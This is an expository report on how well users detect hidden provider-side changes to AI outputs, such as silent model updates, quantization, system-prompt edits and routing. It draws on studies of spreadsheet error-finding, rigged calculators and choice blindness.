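# How well users notice hidden changes in the AI outputs they rely on

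## What a hidden change is and how noticing is measured

Most people who use an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude send requests to a provider, the company that runs the model on its own computers. The provider controls nearly everything that happens between the request and the output, and it can change what users get without telling them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote that certain safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in a blog post by Willison, 2026). These safeguards made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. By 11 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a visible switch to another model. Experiments can test how often users would notice a hidden change, but the results mean little unless it is clear what has changed and what counts as noticing.

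### Where a provider can change the output

A language model in the narrow sense is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely each next piece of text is. Training sets these weights. Users receive the output of a whole system that the provider has built around the weights, and the provider can change that system at six main points.

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, but a product name can point to different snapshots over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. A developer who wrote the name into a program and never read the release notes would have used a succession of models without changing any code.

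Numerical precision is less familiar. A provider can quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds the weights slightly and makes the model cheaper to run. The hosting companies Together AI and Groq both offer the open model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI states that it serves the weights in a compressed format called MXFP4, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq does not disclose its precision. A customer who switches from one host to the other requests the same model by name but cannot tell whether its precision is the same.

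A provider can also change the system prompt, which is text it places ahead of the user's message and which the user usually can't see. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own developer interface does not apply to the same models, so a question answered through one may be refused through the other.

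Routing decides which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that once subscribers reach a limit on the slower, more careful settings, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. Routing need not be hidden. Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, also picks a model automatically, but users can hover over a response to see which one produced it, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026).

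Finally, a provider can change how much computing effort a model uses. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider sets how much. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, also for "Extended", the setting for people who want longer reasoning. It restored Extended on 4 February. For those 25 days, people using Extended got less reasoning than before, although the setting's label had not changed.

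A promise about one of these points does not cover the others. On its developer page *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a given model identifier never change, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can change, and that these updates occasionally alter behaviour. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected differences on a stable identifier to suspect the infrastructure first.

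### Covert alterations, silent updates and ordinary errors

A covert alteration is a deliberate change to outputs that the provider does not reveal to the user receiving them. A silent update, a term from Abraham and Bucknall, is any change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose, whether or not it meant to conceal anything. OpenAI's accidental cut to Extended thinking was a silent update until the company wrote about it, but it was not a covert alteration because it was unintended. Anthropic had described the original safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in a public document, so they were not a silent update, but they were a covert alteration because a user who received a weakened answer would have had no sign of it. Model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one named or paid for, is both when the provider does it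 deliberately and does not disclose it.

An ordinary model error is neither of these, because the system gets something wrong without having changed.

Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong threshold for a tax allowance. The model may simply have made a mistake. A lower-precision copy of the weights may have chosen the wrong figure where the original narrowly favored the right one, or a new instruction to be brief may have stopped the model from checking the figure. The router may have sent the question to a smaller model, or the provider may have deliberately weakened the answer. All of these can produce the same wrong answer, and to tell them apart the user would need the answer the unaltered system would have given, which they do not have.

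Asking again is of limited help in spotting a hidden change, because chatbots usually pick each next word partly at random. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measured the effect of this randomness by running two small open models on 562 prompts and comparing the safety labels of the replies. Two runs of the same weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The original and a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4%, an increase within the margin of error for both models. With the randomness switched off, rerunning the same weights changed nothing, but even a milder 8-bit compression reworded most replies and changed between 3% and 10% of the labels. Compression therefore does affect the replies, but random variation hides the effects from anyone who looks at only a few.

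A model can also change while its average quality stays the same. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that a quantized model can match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right, because losses on some prompts offset gains on others. A company that checks only the overall score misses the change, and a user who asks one of the newly failed questions sees what looks like an ordinary mistake.

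Even systematic testing can fail to show why a system's behaviour varies. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes four sets of probes of deployed systems, one of which repeated queries over 30 days with randomness kept low. Behaviour varied with time, language and the service hosting the model. The study could not cleanly attribute the variation to a particular mechanism, because no public information links the system that answers to the version the developer evaluated.

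### Seeing an error, seeing a change, and knowing who made it

When people say that users "would notice," they may mean any of three things. The first is that users see that an answer is wrong, which requires knowing the subject but not the system. The second is that they see that the system has changed, which requires a memory or record of how it used to behave. A change need not cause errors, as when correct answers become shorter, and an unchanged system can also make errors. The third and hardest is that they correctly attribute the change to the provider rather than to chance, their own wording, or another company between them and the provider.

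In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, partly noticed changes to it. They complained that it had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three separate causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which it announced in a dialog inside the product. From 26 March a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and this made the coding worse. Each change reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

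Anthropic also had trouble explaining the complaints. It found the early reports "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback", its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, even with access to the source code. The assistant's forgetfulness was consistent with both a deliberate downgrade and a bug. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and no one could have confirmed or refuted that from the outputs alone.

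Users sometimes notice what looks like a switch but learn little about it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user complained that requests to a Pro model had been going to a mini model. The reply was that access to certain models may be limited "based on account activity", and that the team could give no further details about these checks.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain why missing a change matters beyond a single answer. People who work with an AI system learn over time which outputs to trust and where the system is weak. An update can make that knowledge outdated without reducing their confidence in it. They use "update opacity" to mean that users cannot understand why the same input now yields a different output, which can remain true after a user notices the difference. For example, a doctor may see that a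 diagnostic tool now flags a scan it used to pass, but not know whether to trust the old result or the new one.

### Directed inspection and incidental noticing

How hard people are looking also matters. Directed inspection is checking by people who have been told to look for errors or changes, such as a volunteer asked to find the mistakes in a spreadsheet. Incidental noticing is spotting an error or change while doing something else, without having been told to look. For example, an analyst copying a total from the same spreadsheet into a budget might stop because the figure looks too large.

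In ordinary chatbot use, noticing is almost entirely incidental. People want the email drafted or the code working, and they check only as much as that requires. Experiments tend to tell participants what to look for, because that makes their responses easier to score. The results therefore probably show close to the best users could do, and a provider who cites them as evidence that users would catch a change is assuming more attention than most users give.

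Incidental noticing and deliberate inspection can be hard to separate. An experimenter who wants to measure incidental noticing must at some point ask whether anything seemed odd, and some people will say yes because the question suggests that there was something to see. Outside the laboratory, noticing can lead to inspection, as when a user notices a fault and sets out to reproduce it. Anthropic credited its fixes to the Claude Code users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

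### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate is the share of real changes or errors that people report. The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged or correct cases that people report as changed or wrong. Both are necessary because the hit rate can mislead on its own, since anyone can reach 100% by reporting a change every time.

Signal-detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, combines the two. It assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence, that this amount fluctuates by chance, and that the observer reports a change whenever it passes a personal threshold. Changed cases give more evidence on average if the observer has any ability at all. The measure d′ (pronounced "dee-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the decisions of language models,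 gives the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point that has that percentage of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Similarly, z(16%) is about −1.

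In an invented test, 50 of 100 chatbot answers come from a secretly altered system and 50 from the original. Ruth reports 40 of the 50 altered answers as changed, a hit rate of 80%, but she also reports 40 of the 50 unaltered ones, a false-alarm rate of 80%. Her d′ is therefore z(80%) − z(80%) = 0.84 − 0.84 = 0. She could have done as well by saying "changed" at random four times out of five without reading the answers. Omar and Ines take the same test.

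| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Omar | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Ines | 30% | 2% | 1.53 |

Ines can tell altered from unaltered answers almost as well as Omar can, but she missed most of the changes because she speaks up only when she is nearly certain. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) describes how a stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms, while a more lenient one raises both. In directed inspection, telling people that there are changes to find may make them readier to report one without making them better at seeing it. A higher hit rate after a warning is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at seeing changes, unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

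The d′ formula fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction, adding half a report to the count and one case to the total. Someone who catches 10 changes out of 10 then scores 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The study also let participants answer "not sure" and left those answers out of d′, so its figure covers only the judgements people were willing to make. More importantly, d′ can't be calculated without unchanged cases. If every item in an experiment contains a seeded error, meaning a mistake the experimenters planted, they can measure only the hit rate, which is the share of those errors that people find.

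The quantization figures show how low d′ can be when a user has little evidence. Suppose a user asks each question once before and once after a suspected change, and reports a change whenever the safety label of the reply differs. At the disagreement rates above, this user would have a hit rate of 19.4% and a false-alarm rate of 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, which gives a d′ of about 0.02. For Qwen2.5-3B, d′ would be about 0.12. Yet running every prompt three times was enough to show that the compressed Qwen model gave less stable labels than the original.

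When altered answers are rare, even a capable observer's reports can be mostly wrong. If a provider altered one answer in a hundred and Omar read a thousand, he would correctly report 8 of the 10 altered answers and wrongly report 198 of the 990 others, so about 4% of his reports would be right.

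## Spreadsheets with planted errors

Unlike a faulty program, which often crashes, a faulty spreadsheet usually just shows a wrong number, which can look as plausible as the right one. An altered chatbot answer also gives no warning, so spreadsheets are a reasonable place to start measuring how often people notice errors. In the usual experiment, called a directed inspection, researchers build a small spreadsheet, plant errors in it and ask people to find them.

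### How many errors inspectors find

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave six small spreadsheets to 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students. Each spreadsheet contained at most two errors, which the researchers considered simple and conspicuous. Participants found about 55% of the errors. The accountants were better at finding accounting errors, but experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices without finding more of the formula errors.

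In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) tested whether the layout was causing people to miss errors. They asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Some worked on paper and others on a screen, and only some could see the formulas behind the numbers. Overall, the students found about half of the errors. Those using paper found more than those using screens, but took longer. Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference, which is surprising because formulas show how the numbers were calculated. Perhaps the students mostly checked the numbers and ignored the formulas.

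In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) also planted eight errors and took steps to stop participants from rushing. Sixty students of management information systems found 63% of the errors when they worked alone. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

Later experiments gave similar results. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average of 60% over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) quotes an earlier average of 63% over eight experiments with 982 participants.

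All these rates come from people whom the researchers had told to look for errors, so they don't measure how often people notice errors they aren't looking for. Even deliberate inspection is unreliable. Most inspectors found more errors than they missed, but a company that relies on one inspector should expect about two errors in five to remain.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones, because researchers can only plant errors they think of and tend to choose ones that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, therefore used errors that people had made by accident. Business students had earlier built income statements from a written description of a company, and 44 of these spreadsheets contained 97 errors in total. Each new participant inspected one spreadsheet,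 knowing only that it might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), so planting errors does not seem to distort the share that people find by much. However, the participants were still students checking a class exercise.

### Professionals and students

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 13 professionals, most of them accountants, with 34 second-year accounting and finance students. The researchers planted 42 errors in a workbook covering payroll, office expenses and five-year projections, and recorded every cell that participants selected or changed. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, while the students corrected 58% in an average of 36 minutes. Both groups mostly ignored four trivial errors, such as misspellings. Excluding these, the rates were about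 77% and 63%.

A follow-up paper, *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), reported that the overall difference was significant in two statistical tests. The professionals worked from an emailed copy with no time limit, while the students had a 60-minute class. But the students finished well within the hour on average, so lack of time probably does not explain their lower score.

Experience did not help with every error. One cell was supposed to warn when expenses exceeded 70,000, but its formula used 7,000, even though the instructions on the sheet gave the correct limit. 38% of the professionals fixed the formula, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals checked the cell twice, for about 12 to 14 seconds each time, and nobody corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic easily and so did not look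 closely at the number. If so, having the same person check a formula again adds very little.

Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet and wrongly multiplied it by four. Among the professionals, 38% corrected the formula properly, while another 46% noticed a problem but made the wrong correction, mostly because they found only one of the two faults. Only 12% of the students fixed it. Counting corrections will therefore give a lower rate than counting detections.

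The recordings also showed that participants who looked at more cells corrected more errors, with the number of cells inspected accounting for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Some of the missed errors were probably in cells that the participant never looked at or looked at for less than a second.

### Which errors people miss

Average detection rates don't show how much detection varies from error to error. This variation is clearest in Warren Anderson's 2004 master's thesis. Anderson had 65 people inspect a spreadsheet by hand in a simulation of Excel. They had used spreadsheets for nearly seven years on average, but they found only 37% of the errors. Panko counts 14 errors in the study. Three had detection rates below 10%, and half had rates below 40%. More than 40% of participants missed even the easiest errors, and nobody found every error.

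Aurigemma and Panko list 15 errors from the same study and the percentage of participants who found each. Only 2% found a year-2000 date problem, 6% found a faulty table lookup, and 8% found one of two faulty counting formulas, but 58% found a formula that left out a variable and 57% found one that covered the wrong range of cells.

Researchers usually sort spreadsheet errors into three types. Powell, Baker and Lawson's *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008) defines a mechanical error as a slip in typing or pointing, a logic error as a wrong function or formula, and an omission error as leaving out something that belongs in the model. Their companion paper, *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008), describes experiments in which students found mechanical errors most easily, then logic errors, then omissions. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives rough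 detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips, 40% to 60% for formula errors, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions.

Anderson's results do not fit this order very well. The error that most people found was an omission, the missing variable, while only 32% found a typing error in the data. Bishop and McDaid's professionals also corrected more of the formula errors (79%) than of the data entry errors (68%). Detection may depend more on whether the spreadsheet contains evidence of the error. A reader can sometimes see from the labels that a formula lacks a variable, but a mistyped sales figure looks like any other sales figure to someone who doesn't have the original.

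The accidental errors in the slow-cooker spreadsheets support this. Aurigemma and Panko separated execution errors, where someone had the right plan but entered it wrongly, from planning errors, where the plan itself was wrong. Inspectors found 69% of the execution errors and 48% of the planning errors. A planning error is a mistake in the developer's thinking, and the finished spreadsheet may carry out the wrong plan perfectly.

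In an earlier experiment, *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid to construct a wall. Crews of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour per person. The students made 30 errors, and 11 of these came from forgetting that each crew had two people. The spreadsheets with this error charged for 24 hours of labor instead of 48. The 24-hour figure looks plausible unless the reader checks the number of workers in the original problem.

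The students were also poor at finding their own errors. Of the 27 with incorrect spreadsheets, 19 tried to debug them after 20 minutes of instruction, and only three succeeded. Panko had expected people to do worse on their own work than on someone else's, because the thinking that produced an error can also hide it. The low success rate is consistent with that, but so many of the errors were omissions that it is hard to tell whether students missed them for that reason or because the work was their own.

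### Why three inspectors do not find 95%

If one inspector finds 63% of the errors, three should find nearly all of them. Each inspector misses 37%. If their misses are independent, meaning that one person's miss says nothing about whether the others will miss the same error, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. Together they should find

1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%.

Panko's groups found 83% of the planted errors. In their meetings, they found only errors that at least one member had already found alone, and one group missed an error that a member had found.

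The same shortfall appears in other data. Bishop and McDaid's students all worked alone, but the researchers grouped them on paper into every possible combination of three and counted an error as corrected if at least one of the three had corrected it. On average, these groups corrected 81% of the errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono on program code in which individuals found 23% of the seeded errors and teams of three found 44%.

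| | One inspector | Three, if misses were independent | Three, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with eight errors | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Workbook with 42 errors (students) | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Program code | 23% | 54% | 44% |

The result in the second row must arise because some errors are hard for nearly everyone, so the three inspectors tend to miss the same ones. Bad teamwork can't explain it, because those teams never met. Differences in ability can't explain it either, because the calculation used every possible trio. This mixed strong and weak students in all proportions, which on average leaves the independent prediction almost unchanged.

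If p is the share of inspectors who find a particular error, three inspectors will find that error with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. The correct prediction for a team is the average of this probability across all the errors. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives too high a prediction whenever some errors are harder to find than others.

Suppose that 80% of inspectors find each of six fairly easy errors, but only 12% find each of two hard ones. These invented figures give an average of 63% for one inspector, as in Panko's experiment. A team of three would find each easy error 99% of the time and each hard one 32% of the time. Its average would be 82%, very close to the 83% that Panko's groups achieved. The second and third inspectors add little on the easy errors, because the first has usually found them already, but they raise the chance of finding a hard error to more than two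 and a half times an individual's. This agrees with Panko's finding that groups helped most with the errors that individuals found difficult.

Anderson's detection rates vary by error, so the same calculation can account for real differences in difficulty. Three inspectors who each find 37% of errors would together find 75% if all 15 errors were equally hard, but they would find 66% when the calculation uses each error's own rate. Because 2% of participants found the date problem, it would take 35 inspectors to have an even chance that at least one of them reported it. Adding inspectors therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests, and it helps least for errors that almost nobody sees.

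### Proofreading, program code and human error

Panko argues that people make and miss errors at similar rates in all tasks of similar mental difficulty, not just in spreadsheets. For simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of code, the usual error rate is 1% to 5%. Four large collections of industrial code inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, and participants in 14 laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. Even low error rates compound in a spreadsheet, because it often passes numbers through a long series of formulas. If each of 100 formulas has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 87%.

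People get 95% or more of their spreadsheet formulas right, but they find only about 60% of the wrong ones. Panko concludes that extra care during development can't make a spreadsheet safe, and that companies need systematic testing by several people.

Panko reports that proofreaders find 85% to 95% of misspellings that are not words, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live". A wrong number in a well-formed cell is rather like a correctly spelled wrong word.

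Program code is closer to spreadsheets. Individual inspectors find 40% to 60% of the errors in code according to Panko's 2008 paper, but 20% to 40% according to the 2016 review. Individuals miss many errors, so software companies inspect code in teams. The standard method, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM, limits a session to about 100 statements and two hours, because people find fewer errors when they go on for longer. A round under these conditions usually finds 60% to 80% of the errors, and companies run several.

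These comparisons are good evidence that people miss many errors even when looking for them. They are weaker evidence for a general rate of about 60%, because the figures range from 20% to 95% depending on the task and the error. Applying a detection rate to a new task requires knowing what kind of error the task involves.

Powell and colleagues doubt that laboratory results transfer easily to the workplace. Spreadsheets in companies are larger and more complex than those in experiments, which should make errors harder to find, but the people who use them know the subject better and have more reason to care. Errors may also come to light over years of use. Panko responds that intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in actual use, mostly by commercial auditing firms, found errors in 94%. Ordinary use had not removed these errors, but the users may not have looked hard for them, since surveys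 find that thorough testing of spreadsheets is rare.

### False alarms and overconfidence

The averages so far are all hit rates, but two of the experiments also give some evidence about false alarms. In Galletta and colleagues' 1996 study, one group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result. These students found no more errors than the others, but they seemed to report fewer correct cells as wrong. The formulas may have helped them dismiss a suspicion. In the wall experiment, students missed errors when debugging their own spreadsheets, but none of those whose spreadsheets were already correct changed anything.

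Inspectors also tend not to know how much they have missed. Panko's 60 students were overconfident when they inspected alone. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment on building spreadsheets in which the gap between confidence and accuracy was even wider. The developers' median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers later asked who was among the 14% who had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

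Panko thinks this comes from the feedback people get. Someone who finds five of eight errors feels thorough because they know about those five and don't know about the three they missed. The same would apply to a manager who signs off on a report after correcting a few figures. Finding some errors can make people more confident in a spreadsheet, even though it may be a sign that there are more.

### What checking software finds

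Spreadsheet-checking programs might find errors more reliably than people do. They flag suspicious cells, such as a number stored as text or a formula that differs from its neighbors, for a person to examine. Early tests with planted errors were encouraging. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a real company's spreadsheet and tried several programs on it. The best program identified 84% of the errors and the worst 27%. However, most of the programs were judged by Nixon, who had planted the errors and knew where they were.

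Anderson tested 11 programs on the same spreadsheet that the 65 people had inspected. The programs found 27% of the errors on average, compared with 37% for people. They caught the number stored as text 82% of the time, while people caught it 15% of the time. But the programs never caught the typing error in the data, which 32% of people found. This suggests that people and software together would find more errors than either alone.

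Error-checking programs look less promising for errors that nobody planted. Aurigemma and Panko ran two of them, Excel's own error checker and Spreadsheet Professional, on the 44 spreadsheets with accidental errors. Five students who knew where the errors were judged whether each program had flagged them in a way that would help an inspector. Only five of the 970 judgements, about 0.5%, were positive, and all five came from the same student. Even if the other four students were too strict, the two programs together flagged only five of the 97 errors, or about 5%, whereas human inspectors found 56%.

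This is probably because the programs look for irregularities in how a spreadsheet is built, and most accidental errors were planning errors. A formula that correctly calculates the wrong thing has no irregularity to flag. The study tested only the flagging functions, not the maps that some programs draw of a spreadsheet's structure.

Powell and colleagues got much better results when they used such maps on spreadsheets from real organizations. In their first 50 spreadsheets, map analysis accounted for 43% of the errors they found, automated tests for 35%, and a final review of the remaining formulas by people for about 18%. Nobody knows how many errors remained, and the people did their review after the software had pointed out the easier cases. Aurigemma and Panko add that the inspectors spent only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and never spoke to the people who built it, so they may have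 missed many planning errors.

Software also produces false alarms, and people sometimes act on them. Panko cites an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker ended up with more grammatical errors than students who did not, because they accepted wrong suggestions.

Language models can read both a spreadsheet's labels and its formulas, which should help with errors of meaning. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a spreadsheet with 12 seeded errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and ChatGPT4o mini found two. The average was eight, or 67%, close to the human average in other experiments. The models' weaknesses differed partly from people's. The better ones reliably caught wrong formula references, but many missed obvious oddities in the numbers, and several overlooked fixed costs that a profit formula had left out. Newer models should do better. However,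 the test used only one spreadsheet with planted errors, and older checking programs that did well on planted errors did worse on accidental ones.

### Checking spreadsheets that AI has written

Many people now ask an AI model to build their spreadsheets. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that AI may reduce small slips, such as mistyped formulas, but can also repeat the same error wherever it reuses a formula. If so, inspectors will see fewer of the errors they are best at catching. Repeated errors are also harder to spot by comparing a cell with its neighbors. The person who asked for the spreadsheet may never have worked out how it should be calculated, so they have less to check it against.

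There is still little direct evidence on how well people inspect such spreadsheets. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, an interface that explains an AI agent's work inside the spreadsheet and lets users explore alternatives. The 16 participants detected an average of 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with an ordinary agent. These counts don't show what share of the issues participants caught, and with so few people the difference could be chance. Participants succeeded in 53% of their tasks with Pista and 50% without it, but they found Pista significantly more helpful and described growing trust in it.

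*TableTalk* (2025) studied an AI assistant that helps people build spreadsheets step by step. Participants did very little testing or debugging with either the assistant or the tool it was compared against. Some who tried to debug struggled because they did not understand the formulas the AI had written. Evaluators found formula errors in finished spreadsheets from both tools.

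## Rigged calculators and swapped choices

Participants in the spreadsheet experiments knew that there might be errors to find, but chatbot users whose provider has altered an answer get no such warning. They are more like the participants in another group of experiments, in which researchers secretly changed a tool or a record that participants had every reason to trust, to see whether anyone objected.

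### A calculator that gives wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, told 240 undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students worked through six arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator. For half of the students, the calculator added 15% to the correct answer on the third and fifth problems. It gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of about 564. Reys and colleagues (1984) and Glasgow and Reys (1998) had already rigged calculators to see how far people who are good with numbers defer to the calculator.

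The researchers counted students as suspicious on a problem if they retyped the whole calculation or entered the correct answer despite what the calculator displayed. Of those who used the calculator, 21% showed suspicion on the subtraction and 7% on the division. Fewer than 2% of students with a normal calculator retyped either calculation, so the retyping by students with a rigged one was almost certainly a reaction to the wrong answers. The researchers also looked for suspicion in an open comment box at the end, where only four of the 120 students with a rigged calculator said that something was wrong with it.

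The 15% errors may have been too subtle. In pilot tests, the researchers tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120%, and only the largest raised suspicion substantially. They used errors of that size in a second study of 120 students, so the calculator's answers were more than double the correct ones. On the subtraction, 61% of users showed suspicion, but only 15% did on the division. Two other problems had answers that broke a rule of arithmetic. When the calculator gave a negative answer for −9 × −7, 58% of users showed suspicion, and when it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, 26% did. Students were no better at noticing these impossible answers than answers that were just far too large. How easily they could have done the calculation themselves seemed to matter more.

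The wording of the problem also mattered. Half of the students saw bare numbers and half saw short stories, in which the subtraction became the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. With the 15% error, the stories made no clear difference. The 120% error made the grandmother 114 years old. Nearly everyone knows roughly how old grandmothers are, and students who read the stories were much more likely to become suspicious. When LaCour and colleagues analysed their studies together, the larger error had no significant effect by itself, and the increase in suspicion seemed to come from the students who had read the stories.

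In every version of the experiment, students who scored higher on a test of numerical understanding were more likely to become suspicious. A four-second delay before each answer, meant to prompt a rough mental estimate, had no effect. Students who became suspicious kept using the calculator as often as before. Many of them may have suspected a typing mistake, since someone who had hit a wrong key would also retype the sum. The 61% may therefore include people who noticed a strange answer but didn't suspect the calculator.

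### Figures wrong by a factor of ten

In *Powers-of-Ten Information Biases*, Ricketts (1990) tested whether people noticed recurring numerical information that was consistently too high or too low by a power of ten. Few participants detected the problem. Larger errors did not significantly increase detection, and neither did specific instructions to look for errors. Those who detected the problem had better strategies for searching and checking.

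Ricketts's explanation is that such information is internally consistent. Suppose a monthly report lists every branch's sales at ten times their true value. The branches still add up to the total, this month's figures look like last month's, and every percentage is correct. A reader who knows the company's bank balance could see the problem at once, but careful study of the report alone would not reveal it. This is also why telling people to look for errors may achieve so little, although a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a modest benefit.

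The same is true of a change that a provider makes to every answer. A user can see the contrast when a chatbot gives one careless answer among many careful ones. But if all its answers become slightly less careful, a new user has nothing to compare them with, and an established user can compare them only with what they remember of earlier answers.

### Choosing one face and getting another

Participants have that memory in experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one has received the option one rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked participants to explain their choice. On three trials, the experimenter used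 a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed 13% of 354 swaps at the time (concurrent detection). Some said only in interviews afterwards that they had noticed a swap (retrospective detection), but all forms of detection together came to no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time to choose did better than those with two or five seconds, but still concurrently detected no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces. Across all conditions, people were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

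Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the swapped-in face had, while others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as her smile, when the woman now shown was solemn. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

Replications with faces have mostly found low detection rates too. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya and colleagues ran a computer version in Singapore. Participants reported 17% of 160 swaps at the time, with no false alarms. These reports came from 12 of the 32 participants, and another 12 mentioned the swaps only when the researchers asked about problems afterwards. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between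 neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, counting reports made both at the time and afterwards.

### Reversed answers to surveys

People should notice a change to their own moral or political opinions more easily than a change to their choice between two strangers' faces, since that preference is slight and soon forgotten. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. A slip of paper with some of the statements on it then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were to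 reversed statements.

Participants detected 34% of the reversals of general moral principles at the time and another 11% afterwards. For current political issues, they detected 49% at the time and 1% afterwards. These rates are much higher than for faces, but 69% of participants still accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. Even so, they missed 31% of the reversals where they had originally chosen an end of the scale.

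A year later, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) reported a similar experiment conducted during a Swedish general election. They altered voters' answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. Detection was better in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), where 88 participants each had three ratings altered and noticed 40.5% of the changes. The rate rose from 35% for the first alteration to 47% for the third, so some people probably became suspicious.

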